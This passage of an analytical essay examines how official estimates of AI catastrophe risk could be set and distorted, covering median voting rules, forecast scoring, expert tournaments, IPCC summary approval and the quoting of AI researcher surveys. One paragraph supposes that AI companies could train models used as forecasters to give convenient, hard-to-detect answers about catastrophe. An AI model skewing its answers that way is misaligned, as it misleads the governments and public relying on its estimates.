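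Under the mean, nearly everyone has a reason to exaggerate. If all nine members exaggerated as effectively as they could, the member who believes the risk is 40% would say 100%, the member who believes it is 20% would say 80%, and the other seven would say zero. The mean would then be 20%, more than twice the mean of their honest answers, and no member could bring it closer to their own belief by changing only their own answer.

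Moulin also showed that other rules besides the ordinary median have this property. Designers can add fixed answers to the members' answers and take the median of the whole set, provided there are fewer fixed answers than members. With nine members, adding six answers of 100% and two of 0% makes the result the third-highest of the members' answers, which is 10% here. Negotiators who wanted a cautious estimate could use that rule without giving anyone a reason to exaggerate. The rule would still be vulnerable to appointments, since replacing the two members with the highest answers as before would cut the estimate from 10% to 2%.

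These results depend on three conditions from *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*. The possible outcomes must lie along an interval, as probabilities do. Each member must have one preferred outcome and like other outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. The rule must use only the members' preferred outcomes.

The condition about preferences could fail in a political fight. A member who wants no regulation might like 0.1% best but prefer an absurd 60% to a credible 5%, because governments would ignore the higher figure. That member might sometimes gain by giving a very high answer.

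In Moulin's theorem, "honest" members report the result they want, which need not be the probability they believe. Suppose a member believes the risk is 5% but wants the official figure to be 0.1% because his employer would benefit. The median limits how much he can distort the figure, but it gives him no reason to report anything other than 0.1%.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

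Forecasters on ordinary questions have a reason to say what they believe, because someone will later check. A common check is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the penalty she expects is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so she does best by reporting her real belief.

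If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to impose the first part of the penalty. The forecaster can only face the second part, (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever she believes. In every future where anyone is alive to check, a forecaster who honestly reports a 10% risk will look slightly worse than one who reports zero. A promise to judge the experts later would therefore push their estimates down.

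Enough people would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity to score forecasts of it, but they might have to wait decades to do so. Ten years without such a catastrophe would barely distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 10%, as the earlier calculation showed.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose judging forecasters partly by how well they predict each other's forecasts. They call this a "silver-standard" measure and warn that it is an imperfect substitute for checking forecasts against events.

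In their preferred version, reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two separate teams (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other team to study the question carefully, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth. She learns her score within days, even if the question concerns the year 2100.

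The method works only if forecasters expect others to make an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same prediction of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could win by agreeing on a careful estimate of 500 million, on 100 million from a quick web search, or on zero. Careful work becomes the only stable choice if everyone knows that at least one of them will do it and expects careful people to reach the same answer.

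Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things that they could check within a month, such as oil prices, the weather and Covid-19 cases. Some participants were promised prizes for matching the real outcomes, and others for matching the forecasts of a panel of elite forecasters. On the main measure, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered participants' whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching outcomes.

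This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence that the method works for forecasts of extinction, because the elite panel had already shown its skill on short-term questions, and nobody has a comparable record on extinction. If the whole panel shares a mistake, forecasters score better by repeating it.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method is "not knave-proof". Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance. The paper's suggested remedies include keeping team membership anonymous, but that would be difficult when governments appoint the members publicly. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem when anyone might find the information, but not when it is confidential. An AI company employee who knew of an alarming test result would score better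 by forecasting as if it did not exist.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to apply these methods to extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Participants worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded both good arguments and good forecasts, using reciprocal scoring for long-term questions.

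The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Only the experts' median would therefore have exceeded a 1% ceiling for the century.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. If that is right, an official panel could not rely on discussion to cancel out the effect of who was appointed.

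The experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who think a risk is serious naturally seek out others who work on it, so this difference does not show that the experts were wrong. But recruiting the experts differently could have produced a different median.

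Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' answers, would not have settled which group to trust. Participants with better scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk, so giving them more weight would have lowered the result. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had discussed forecasts together for years. Someone who knows a small group well can predict its opinions without knowing more about AI.

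The participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first results, for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

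Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risk, so a panel could not use these results to pick members with reliable views on extinction.

Picking members only for their record of predicting AI progress could also create a conflict of interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic but came closer than most people. They also have the most money at stake in an official estimate. Moreover, predicting what AI will be able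 to do is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill people.

### Later panels

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its first results showed much smaller differences between groups than the tournament had. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found few differences between experts and superforecasters, and no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy.

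By the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts of AI's future abilities. Both groups predicted when most LEAP panellists would agree that AI could beat 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this happened before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's impact since 2025, the superforecasters by more.

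In the next survey, in May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. On this question, a panel of ordinary citizens would have produced a much lower figure than a panel of experts or superforecasters.

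The experts' median probability of a much larger catastrophe by 2100, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, was 5%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% for a similar event. AI improved faster between the two forecasts than most forecasters had expected, so the fall is probably partly due to LEAP's different and broader membership. The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 also depended on the assumed pace of AI progress up to 2030. It was 2% if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid.

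A forecast of opinions can easily be mistaken for a forecast of events. One early LEAP question asked panellists to predict what other panellists would say, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error. An official body that used reciprocal scoring would have to avoid the same mistake, and many more people would read its estimate.

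In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a forecast with no human members, which takes the median of four leading AI models' answers. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 6%, three times the LEAP experts' 2% on a similar question. The models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

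Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, though researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds of question. But the choice of models can change the estimate, just as the choice of people can. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with a second model that agreed with Opus 5 would lower the median for 2050 from 6% to less than 4%.

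The institute limits its own discretion by choosing the models that score highest on a public index of capabilities, one from each family. All four of the first models still came from Anthropic or OpenAI. There is no evidence that either company has trained its models to give convenient answers about catastrophe, but if a treaty relied on those answers, both companies would have a reason to do so, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

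## How governments edit a scientific summary

Once experts have agreed on a number, most ministers and reporters will read only the sentence that reports it. The UN Panel's members write that sentence without needing any government's approval. Governments have more control at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for them since 1988. Its scientists write reports that often exceed 1,000 pages, but governments must agree to every sentence of the summary for policymakers, the short document at the front.

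Researchers have compared the IPCC's drafts with its approved summaries in unusual detail. Their comparisons are the best available evidence of how governments would edit an official estimate of AI risk if they could.

### How the IPCC approves a sentence

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (limiting emissions). Each group produces a report with its own summary, and a synthesis report combines all three. Governments take part from the start by approving the outlines. De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" even at that stage.

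The authors then draft the report themselves, with rounds of outside review. When it is finished, they send governments a draft summary and revise it after receiving written comments. They also try to spot sentences that a government might refuse outright. De Pryck notes that this can lead authors to censor themselves, though they sometimes keep a contentious sentence and argue for it.

The approval session usually takes a week. Delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence while the authors sit on a podium and answer objections:

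1. If nobody objects to a sentence, it stands. Silence counts as agreement.
2. If a few delegations are unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the room or in the corridor.
3. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a contact group. This is a formal side meeting under two government delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
4. The smaller group brings any compromise back to the full session.
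5. If there is no compromise, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or the governments can agree to delete the sentence.

*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) calls the authors the "designated judges" of whether a new wording fits the underlying report. They can refuse text that contradicts the chapters, but they usually have much less power to stop governments from making an accurate sentence vaguer or removing it. In 2014 delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis summary. John Broome, a philosopher who was one of the authors, recalls that the delegates became more cooperative when authors threatened to resign.

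According to Hughes, oil and coal lobbyists and environmental campaigners could suggest wording for the first summary at these sessions in 1990. During work on the second round of reports, a co-chair asked observers to leave the discussion to governments.

In Stockholm in September 2013, representatives of 116 governments spent four days and nights negotiating the summary of the physical science, according to IISD (2013), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The draft said the warming of the climate system was "unequivocal". Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2013* (2013) records that Saudi Arabia called the statement "alarmist" and asked for qualifications, but gave way after more than a dozen countries defended it.

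The delegates also argued about how to describe the slower warming of the previous 15 years. The United States and Brazil asked for figures with different starting years. One of the authors replied that the report had not evaluated this, but the authors then did the calculation during the session. The results went into a footnote to the summary, which gave trends of 0.13°C per decade from 1995, 0.14°C from 1996 and 0.07°C from 1997. Moving the start from 1996 to 1997 halved the trend, so the footnote served as a warning not to make too much of the slowdown. The request improved the summary, but it also added figures that the authors had not calculated before the session.

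### The carbon budget of 2013

The hardest argument in Stockholm was about the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that humanity can emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. The carbon budget is the closest precedent for a risk budget, since both are ceilings that countries would have to share.

A carbon budget is possible because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide causes roughly the same amount of extra warming, whenever it is emitted. A temperature limit therefore corresponds to a fixed total of emissions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 billion tonnes remain and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. The budget will run out in 25 years, after which emissions must fall to about zero. The budget does not specify each country's share, but if rich countries use 600 billion tonnes, only 400 billion are left for everyone else.

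No government had asked the IPCC for a carbon budget. *Changing climate change* (Lahn 2020) traces it to scientists who had published studies of the idea in 2008 and 2009, some of whom openly wanted to change how governments set climate targets. When they presented their results to UN negotiators, they were told that the findings would have to "go through the IPCC process" before policymakers could really consider them. Several of them then contributed to the relevant chapter of the IPCC's report. Some of the scientists in Stockholm therefore had political aims, as governments did, although the scientists had peer-reviewed evidence for theirs.

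China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on the carbon budget. One criticism was that a graph of warming against total carbon dioxide ignored other greenhouse gases. This was a fair scientific point that also suited countries that burned or sold a lot of fossil fuel. The authors had expected resistance and had backed every sentence about the budget in their chapter with many references. Colleagues elsewhere supplied new figures whenever delegates asked for them. The objectors gave in during the early hours of the final day, with a press conference already scheduled. The passage was approved with some additions and was reportedly the last part of the summary to pass.

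A year later, governments influenced the budget in a different way. The synthesis report included a table of budgets for different temperature limits. Some developing countries wanted a 1.5°C limit and asked for a matching budget, but scientists had published very little on a limit that low. The report's writers worked out figures from models designed for higher temperatures. According to Lahn, they included these weakly supported numbers because they feared that those countries would otherwise oppose the whole table. The table passed without controversy, even though it also showed that the world's fossil fuel reserves greatly exceeded the budget.

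### The income groups of 2014

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin in April 2014 to consider the mitigation summary, after experts and governments had sent in more than 38,000 comments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). Governments removed the draft's figures showing the world's emissions by region and by countries' income because they could not agree on them.

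In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) counted three figures and ten panels of figures that were removed. A section on international cooperation also shrank from 677 words to 233. All this material remained available elsewhere, because the approval session did not change the chapters or the Technical Summary, a longer digest for specialists.

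Governments could object to the figures without disputing the emissions data. The UN climate treaty sorts countries into developed and developing, and governments were about to negotiate a new agreement in Paris. A graph that grouped emissions by countries' current income would draw attention to countries that the treaty classed as developing but whose emissions were rising fast, while a graph of emissions since 1850 would draw attention to Europe and North America. Both graphs could be accurate, so governments could not use the data to decide which one belonged in a summary.

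The objectors also had reason to distrust the people who made the choice. Hughes calculates that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries in the two most recent rounds of reports, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%. She sees the approval session as a place for developing countries to challenge a framing written mostly by Northern scientists.

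Afterwards the journal *Science* asked whether the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, said it had not, though he would have liked wider agreement on how well past climate policies had worked. PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) quotes his warning that the IPCC must find a way to get policy assessments through approval or risk becoming less relevant.

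Governments may have kept the budget but cut the income groups because the budget was a total for the whole world and left readers to work out the shares, whereas the figures attached emissions to recognisable groups of countries. But two cases cannot establish a rule. In the same round of reports, governments deleted a box about "dangerous" climate change from the synthesis summary, yet they approved a box on the same subject in the summary on impacts and made it a third longer. Mach and colleagues partly attribute such differences to how chairs run a session.

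### What changes before and during a session

Disputes like these attract attention because they are unusual. To find out what normally happens, Mach and colleagues took eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth rounds of reports and compared the drafts governments received with the final versions. All eight became longer, by 17% to 53%.

Politically sensitive passages often grew the most. The text on the carbon budget went from 145 words to 275, and the text on the slower warming of recent years from 54 to 128. Delegates who disagreed usually compromised by adding explanation and qualifications. They made large deletions mainly when they could not compromise. The 2014 mitigation summary was one of two summaries in which governments and authors removed more than 30 words for every 100 they added.

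For the 2014 summary on climate impacts, Mach and colleagues also had the draft the authors prepared after the written comments and before the session. They identified 886 changes, of which the authors had made 598, about two thirds, before delegates met. They assigned each change up to two purposes. Before the session, the most common purposes were clarity and scientific rigour. Making the text more relevant to policy accounted for 15% of purposes during the session, up from 6% before it.

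These counts show that most editing is mundane and that much of it happens before the session that outsiders watch. They don't measure how much each change mattered, since adding an example to a table counts as one change, and so could weakening the main finding. The researchers were also judging their own work. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary on impacts, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Their inside knowledge helped them identify the purpose of each change, but someone less fond of the process might have classified some changes differently.

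### Whose comments succeed

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, examined the 4,954 written comments that governments submitted on a draft of the 2022 mitigation summary, which was about 40 pages long. They excluded grammar corrections, comments from the European Union, and comments that made several points or covered several passages, which left 3,646. Assistants compared the text before and after revision and found that the summary's drafters had acted on 31% of these comments and that 8% led to deletions.

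These rates do not measure distortion, because the assistants counted a comment as accepted if any change addressed its substance, including changes that improved the summary. For example, the United States asked why wind power supplied more electricity than solar power from the same installed capacity, and the authors added an explanation.

More worryingly, Crippa and Bayer found that authors were more likely to act on a government's comment when more of those responsible for the passage were academics from its country. Each passage in the summary cites the chapters it comes from, so the researchers could identify the responsible authors and the countries where they worked. They compared comments on the same passage and allowed for each country's usual success rate. For instance, British academics made up 12% of the team behind a passage on energy demand, which raised the chance that the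 authors would act on a British comment by about nine percentage points.

Crippa and Bayer attribute this to academics' career incentives. Governments appoint experts to national commissions and decide which research to fund, so an academic may gain from a summary that reflects the home government's priorities. The researchers doubt that governments apply direct pressure, because they found no clear effect for authors outside research, a group that includes ministry officials. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimated effect for this group was not much smaller than for academics, only less certain. For each percentage point of the team that came from the commenting country, a comment's chance of success rose by 0.7 points if the authors were academics and by 0.5 points if they worked outside research.

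There is also an innocent explanation. Officials and academics in the same country read the same studies and often know each other. A government may simply write better comments on subjects its own scientists understand well, and any author might accept them.

Crippa and Bayer ran an experiment that could have ruled this out. They invited 1,201 current and former IPCC authors to a survey that showed them six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment. The researchers randomized whether a comment appeared to come from the respondent's own country. The 167 authors in the main analysis were about five percentage points less likely to accept comments from their own government, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers say they would have needed about 400 authors to detect an effect of that size.

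The researchers suggest that authors behaved differently in the survey because they were deciding alone, rather than in teams as they do in practice, and had no full report with which to justify a choice. This may be right, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. There is good evidence that authors are more receptive to comments from their own country's government, but no good evidence yet of why.

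The pattern would matter for an AI panel whatever its cause. A panel that picks members for expertise in advanced AI will probably recruit heavily from the United States and China. Even if nobody gave those members instructions, comments from the two governments with the most at stake might succeed more often than comments from other countries.

### Whether summaries soften the science

Critics often say that governments water down the IPCC's findings. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* describes a later session in Switzerland at which several countries lobbied to weaken or remove references to the environmental costs of fossil fuels and meat. According to the news reports it summarises, some delegates obtained changes that contradicted the scientific evidence. If so, the authors' power to refuse such changes did not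 prevent them.

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, found a tendency in the opposite direction. They used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six rounds of IPCC reports, published between 1990 and 2023, and from ten large American and British news outlets. Some pairs linked the Technical Summary to the summary for policymakers, and others linked the summary for policymakers to a news story. At both steps, claims shifted towards the severe end of the evidence but stayed within the ranges that scientists accepted.

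For example, suppose the Technical Summary says that the sea will rise by between 0.28 and 1.01 metres by 2100. A summary that warns of a rise of "up to a metre" is accurate but gives readers a more alarming picture. Galiani and colleagues attribute most of the shift to this kind of emphasis. Summaries dropped statements of uncertainty less often than they changed the emphasis, and they hardly ever picked out the worst emissions scenarios.

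The shift was real but modest. Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* reports that three language models scored each pair on a scale from −2 (much milder) to +2 (much more severe). From the Technical Summary to the summary for policymakers, the average shift was between 4% and 13% of the maximum, depending on the round. The top of that range is 0.26 points, equivalent to about one claim in four becoming one step more severe and the rest staying the same.

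A language model can score far more claims than any team of readers, and it applies the same instructions to every claim. But severity is a matter of judgment. The models' training data includes a great deal of climate journalism, and their scores may reflect its judgments of what sounds severe. All three models produced the same overall pattern, though one scored consistently lower than the others. Their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between people with different backgrounds, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts.

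Using this result to judge governments has two larger problems. The comparison covers every change between the Technical Summary and the approved text, so it combines the authors' choices with the governments' edits. The authors may have written a severe draft that governments then softened a little. Scoring matched pairs also tends to miss deletions, because a deleted claim has no partner in the summary to compare it with. The removal of the income figures in 2014 would barely affect the score. Governments could therefore remove the findings that embarrassed them and still leave a summary whose remaining sentences leaned towards severity.

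Pielke, a long-standing critic of the IPCC, thinks the result refutes a 2013 paper by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues. They argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", understating risks because their profession values restraint and they fear being called alarmist. But Brysse and colleagues compared scientists' projections with what the evidence warranted, while Galiani and colleagues compared a short IPCC document with a longer one. If cautious scientists write a Technical Summary that is too mild, a shorter summary that emphasises the top of its ranges could be closer to the truth.

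The same could happen with AI. Maria Ressa's remarks about the drawbacks of consensus suggest that forty experts who have to agree may settle on a cautious range. Whoever writes the headline may then quote only its upper end.

### The case for letting governments approve the text

Supporters of approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. In 2009 Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN climate summit that all the world's governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". A delegate who has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. Geden (2025) observes that governments in UN climate talks usually do not question the approved view.

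The carbon budget shows what approval can achieve. Before 2013 it was an idea in scientific journals. Within two years, the Paris Agreement included an aim to balance emissions and removals of greenhouse gases, in line with the budget's implication that carbon dioxide emissions must eventually stop. Greta Thunberg later told an audience that they could find her movement's "opinions" on the page of an IPCC report that gives the remaining budget. Campaigners have also used approved summaries as evidence in court.

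A government that approves a summary may still not stand by the report. After approving the summary of a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Approval also cannot bind a government that does not take part, and the United States is now absent from the IPCC.

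The evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Governments edit the summaries under published rules, and those with opposing interests resist each other, so no single party has had lasting control. The system is better described as a negotiation in which scientists have some say.

### What a session would do to one AI probability

Suppose governments adopted the IPCC's procedure for an official estimate of AI risk, and the experts wrote in their draft that, under present laws, AI had a 0.5% to 4% chance of killing more than a million people within a decade. The figures are invented for this example.

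Authors would have less power to defend a summary of AI catastrophe risk against government edits than climate scientists had in 2013 to defend theirs. The climate scientists could point to measurements and models that agreed closely, and could run new calculations overnight. A chapter on AI catastrophe would have to include estimates from well under 1% to above 10%, as well as the views of experts who reject such estimates altogether. Authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but almost any wording would be consistent with a chapter that included all of these views.

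A delegation that disliked the sentence could start by asking for a wider range, correctly pointing out that the chapter cites serious estimates of 0.1% and 10%. The authors could agree to "between 0.1% and 10%" without saying anything false, but the new range would be much less useful because it could support either doing nothing or halting development. Widening could also backfire on a government that wanted a low figure. If a treaty used the midpoint, the official risk would rise from 2.25% to 5.05%. Delegates would therefore want to know how a treaty would use the range before they agreed to change it.

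Governments could even more easily add conditions to an estimate. In the LEAP survey, for instance, experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5% overall, 2% if AI progressed slowly, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. A summary could include the 2% and the 10% but omit the 5% and the likelihood of rapid progress. Both figures would be accurate, and each government could quote the one it preferred.

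Delegates might also ask for words in place of numbers. The IPCC has a standard vocabulary for probabilities, in which "exceptionally unlikely" means a chance of 0% to 1%. A 0.9% chance of a million deaths would qualify. That is an expected 9,000 deaths, but most readers would take "exceptionally unlikely" to mean they need not worry. Delegations that wanted strict rules could instead ask for "as high as 4%", which would be just as faithful to the draft.

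If governments still disagreed, they could leave the number out of the summary and keep it in the full report or an annex, as happened to the income figures. Researchers and campaigners could still quote it, but governments could reply that they had never approved it. Few other people would read that far. IPCC authors told Hughes that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter.

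The most drastic option would be to delete the number from everything the governments approve. They could then use the omission as an argument. Countries that produce fossil fuels successfully lobbied to keep an IPCC summary from mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out. Later, at the UN climate talks in December 2023, the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding, said there was "no science" behind demands for one. A government that had helped to delete an AI probability could truthfully say that the official summary gave none.

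The history of climate summaries suggests that governments would most likely widen the range and add conditions, since sensitive passages usually grow and the authors would have little ground for refusing. Governments would be more likely to delete the estimate if a treaty already tied it to limits on particular countries. In Stockholm, many governments helped the climate scientists by opposing Saudi Arabia and supporting the strong wording on warming. AI lacks a similar group of supporters, since the United States and China would both have reasons to prefer a vague figure and it is not obvious which countries would defend a precise one.

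## How campaigners and critics have used survey figures on AI extinction

Once a probability is public, governments can no longer edit it, but campaigners, their opponents and reporters can still choose how to quote it. No official estimate exists yet, so they have argued over surveys of AI researchers. The most famous figure, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, comes from 162 people's answers to one question in 2022.

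### From 162 answers to "half of AI researchers"

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

For the main question on risk, respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. About 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

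To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts asked random groups of respondents more specific questions. One group of 149 gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another group of 162 gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.

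These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one kind of AI-caused extinction and cannot be more likely than all kinds combined. AI Impacts itself pointed this out, and suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or to people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

In 2023 Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told an audience that "50 percent of AI researchers believe there's a 10 percent or greater chance" of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI, according to BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers*. Harris kept the part about control but described the respondents as AI researchers in general. He also left out disempowerment, although the 10% also covers futures in which people survive under the permanent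 rule of machines. He used the highest median available. The other two questions each had a median of 5%, and a similar question in a 2019 survey by other researchers had a median of 2%.

### What critics objected to and how AI Impacts replied

Critics soon attacked the slogan, including Sundin in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Sundin also recommended a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. One objection was that only 162 people had answered the question, less than 4% of those AI Impacts had contacted.

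That figure is correct but a poor basis for an argument. AI Impacts chose at random who would see the question, so the 162 represent the other respondents fairly well, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Most of the remaining 96% either never replied or never saw the question, and nobody knows how they would have answered. Saying that only 4% of researchers were worried would be at least as misleading as Harris's version.

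The 83% who did not reply are a bigger problem. If researchers who see at least a 10% risk were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they could make up half of the respondents but only a quarter of the researchers contacted.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mainly with evidence from the next round, in 2023. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. The response rate was 15%, and Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys which implies that about 10% is normal for such a large mailing.

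Her best evidence is that respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because it alarms them, so the 5% is probably not the result of alarmed people choosing to take part.

But if people who had barely thought about the question gave the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may not reflect much expertise. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, similarly doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". He also thought that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Dietterich had read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them, so he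 is one sceptic missing from the results. Grace accepts that some people refuse for such reasons but thinks they are few.

Other critics have pointed out that AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The funders' views may still have influenced which questions AI Impacts thought worth asking, but they are less likely to explain the answers.

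### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report how the results varied with the wording:

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
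| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The result behind the slogan held up when four times as many researchers answered. Harris could accurately have said that about half of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control, and an opponent could have replied, also accurately, that 62% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%.

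Some reports of the survey were wrong. In January 2024 Semafor reported that nearly 58% of the researchers "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". But 58% had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, assuming that machines would surpass people at everything. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance thinks it very unlikely to happen. Some readers made the opposite mistake, and AI Impacts had to explain in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that a median of 5% did not mean that 5% of researchers expected disaster.

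AI has advanced so much since 2023 that these results are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked about newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts' FAQ still lists them as coming. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a different survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This finding is about policy preferences and can't be converted into a probability, since a researcher might want to slow down because of a 1% risk or a 50% one.

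### How people quoted the risk in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk how real the prospect was of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%". *AI Industry Leaders*, by the campaign group ControlAI, quotes both numbers. In September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave only the higher one, reporting that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%". Axios listed this among estimates of extinction, along with the 25% chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover many outcomes that leave most people alive.

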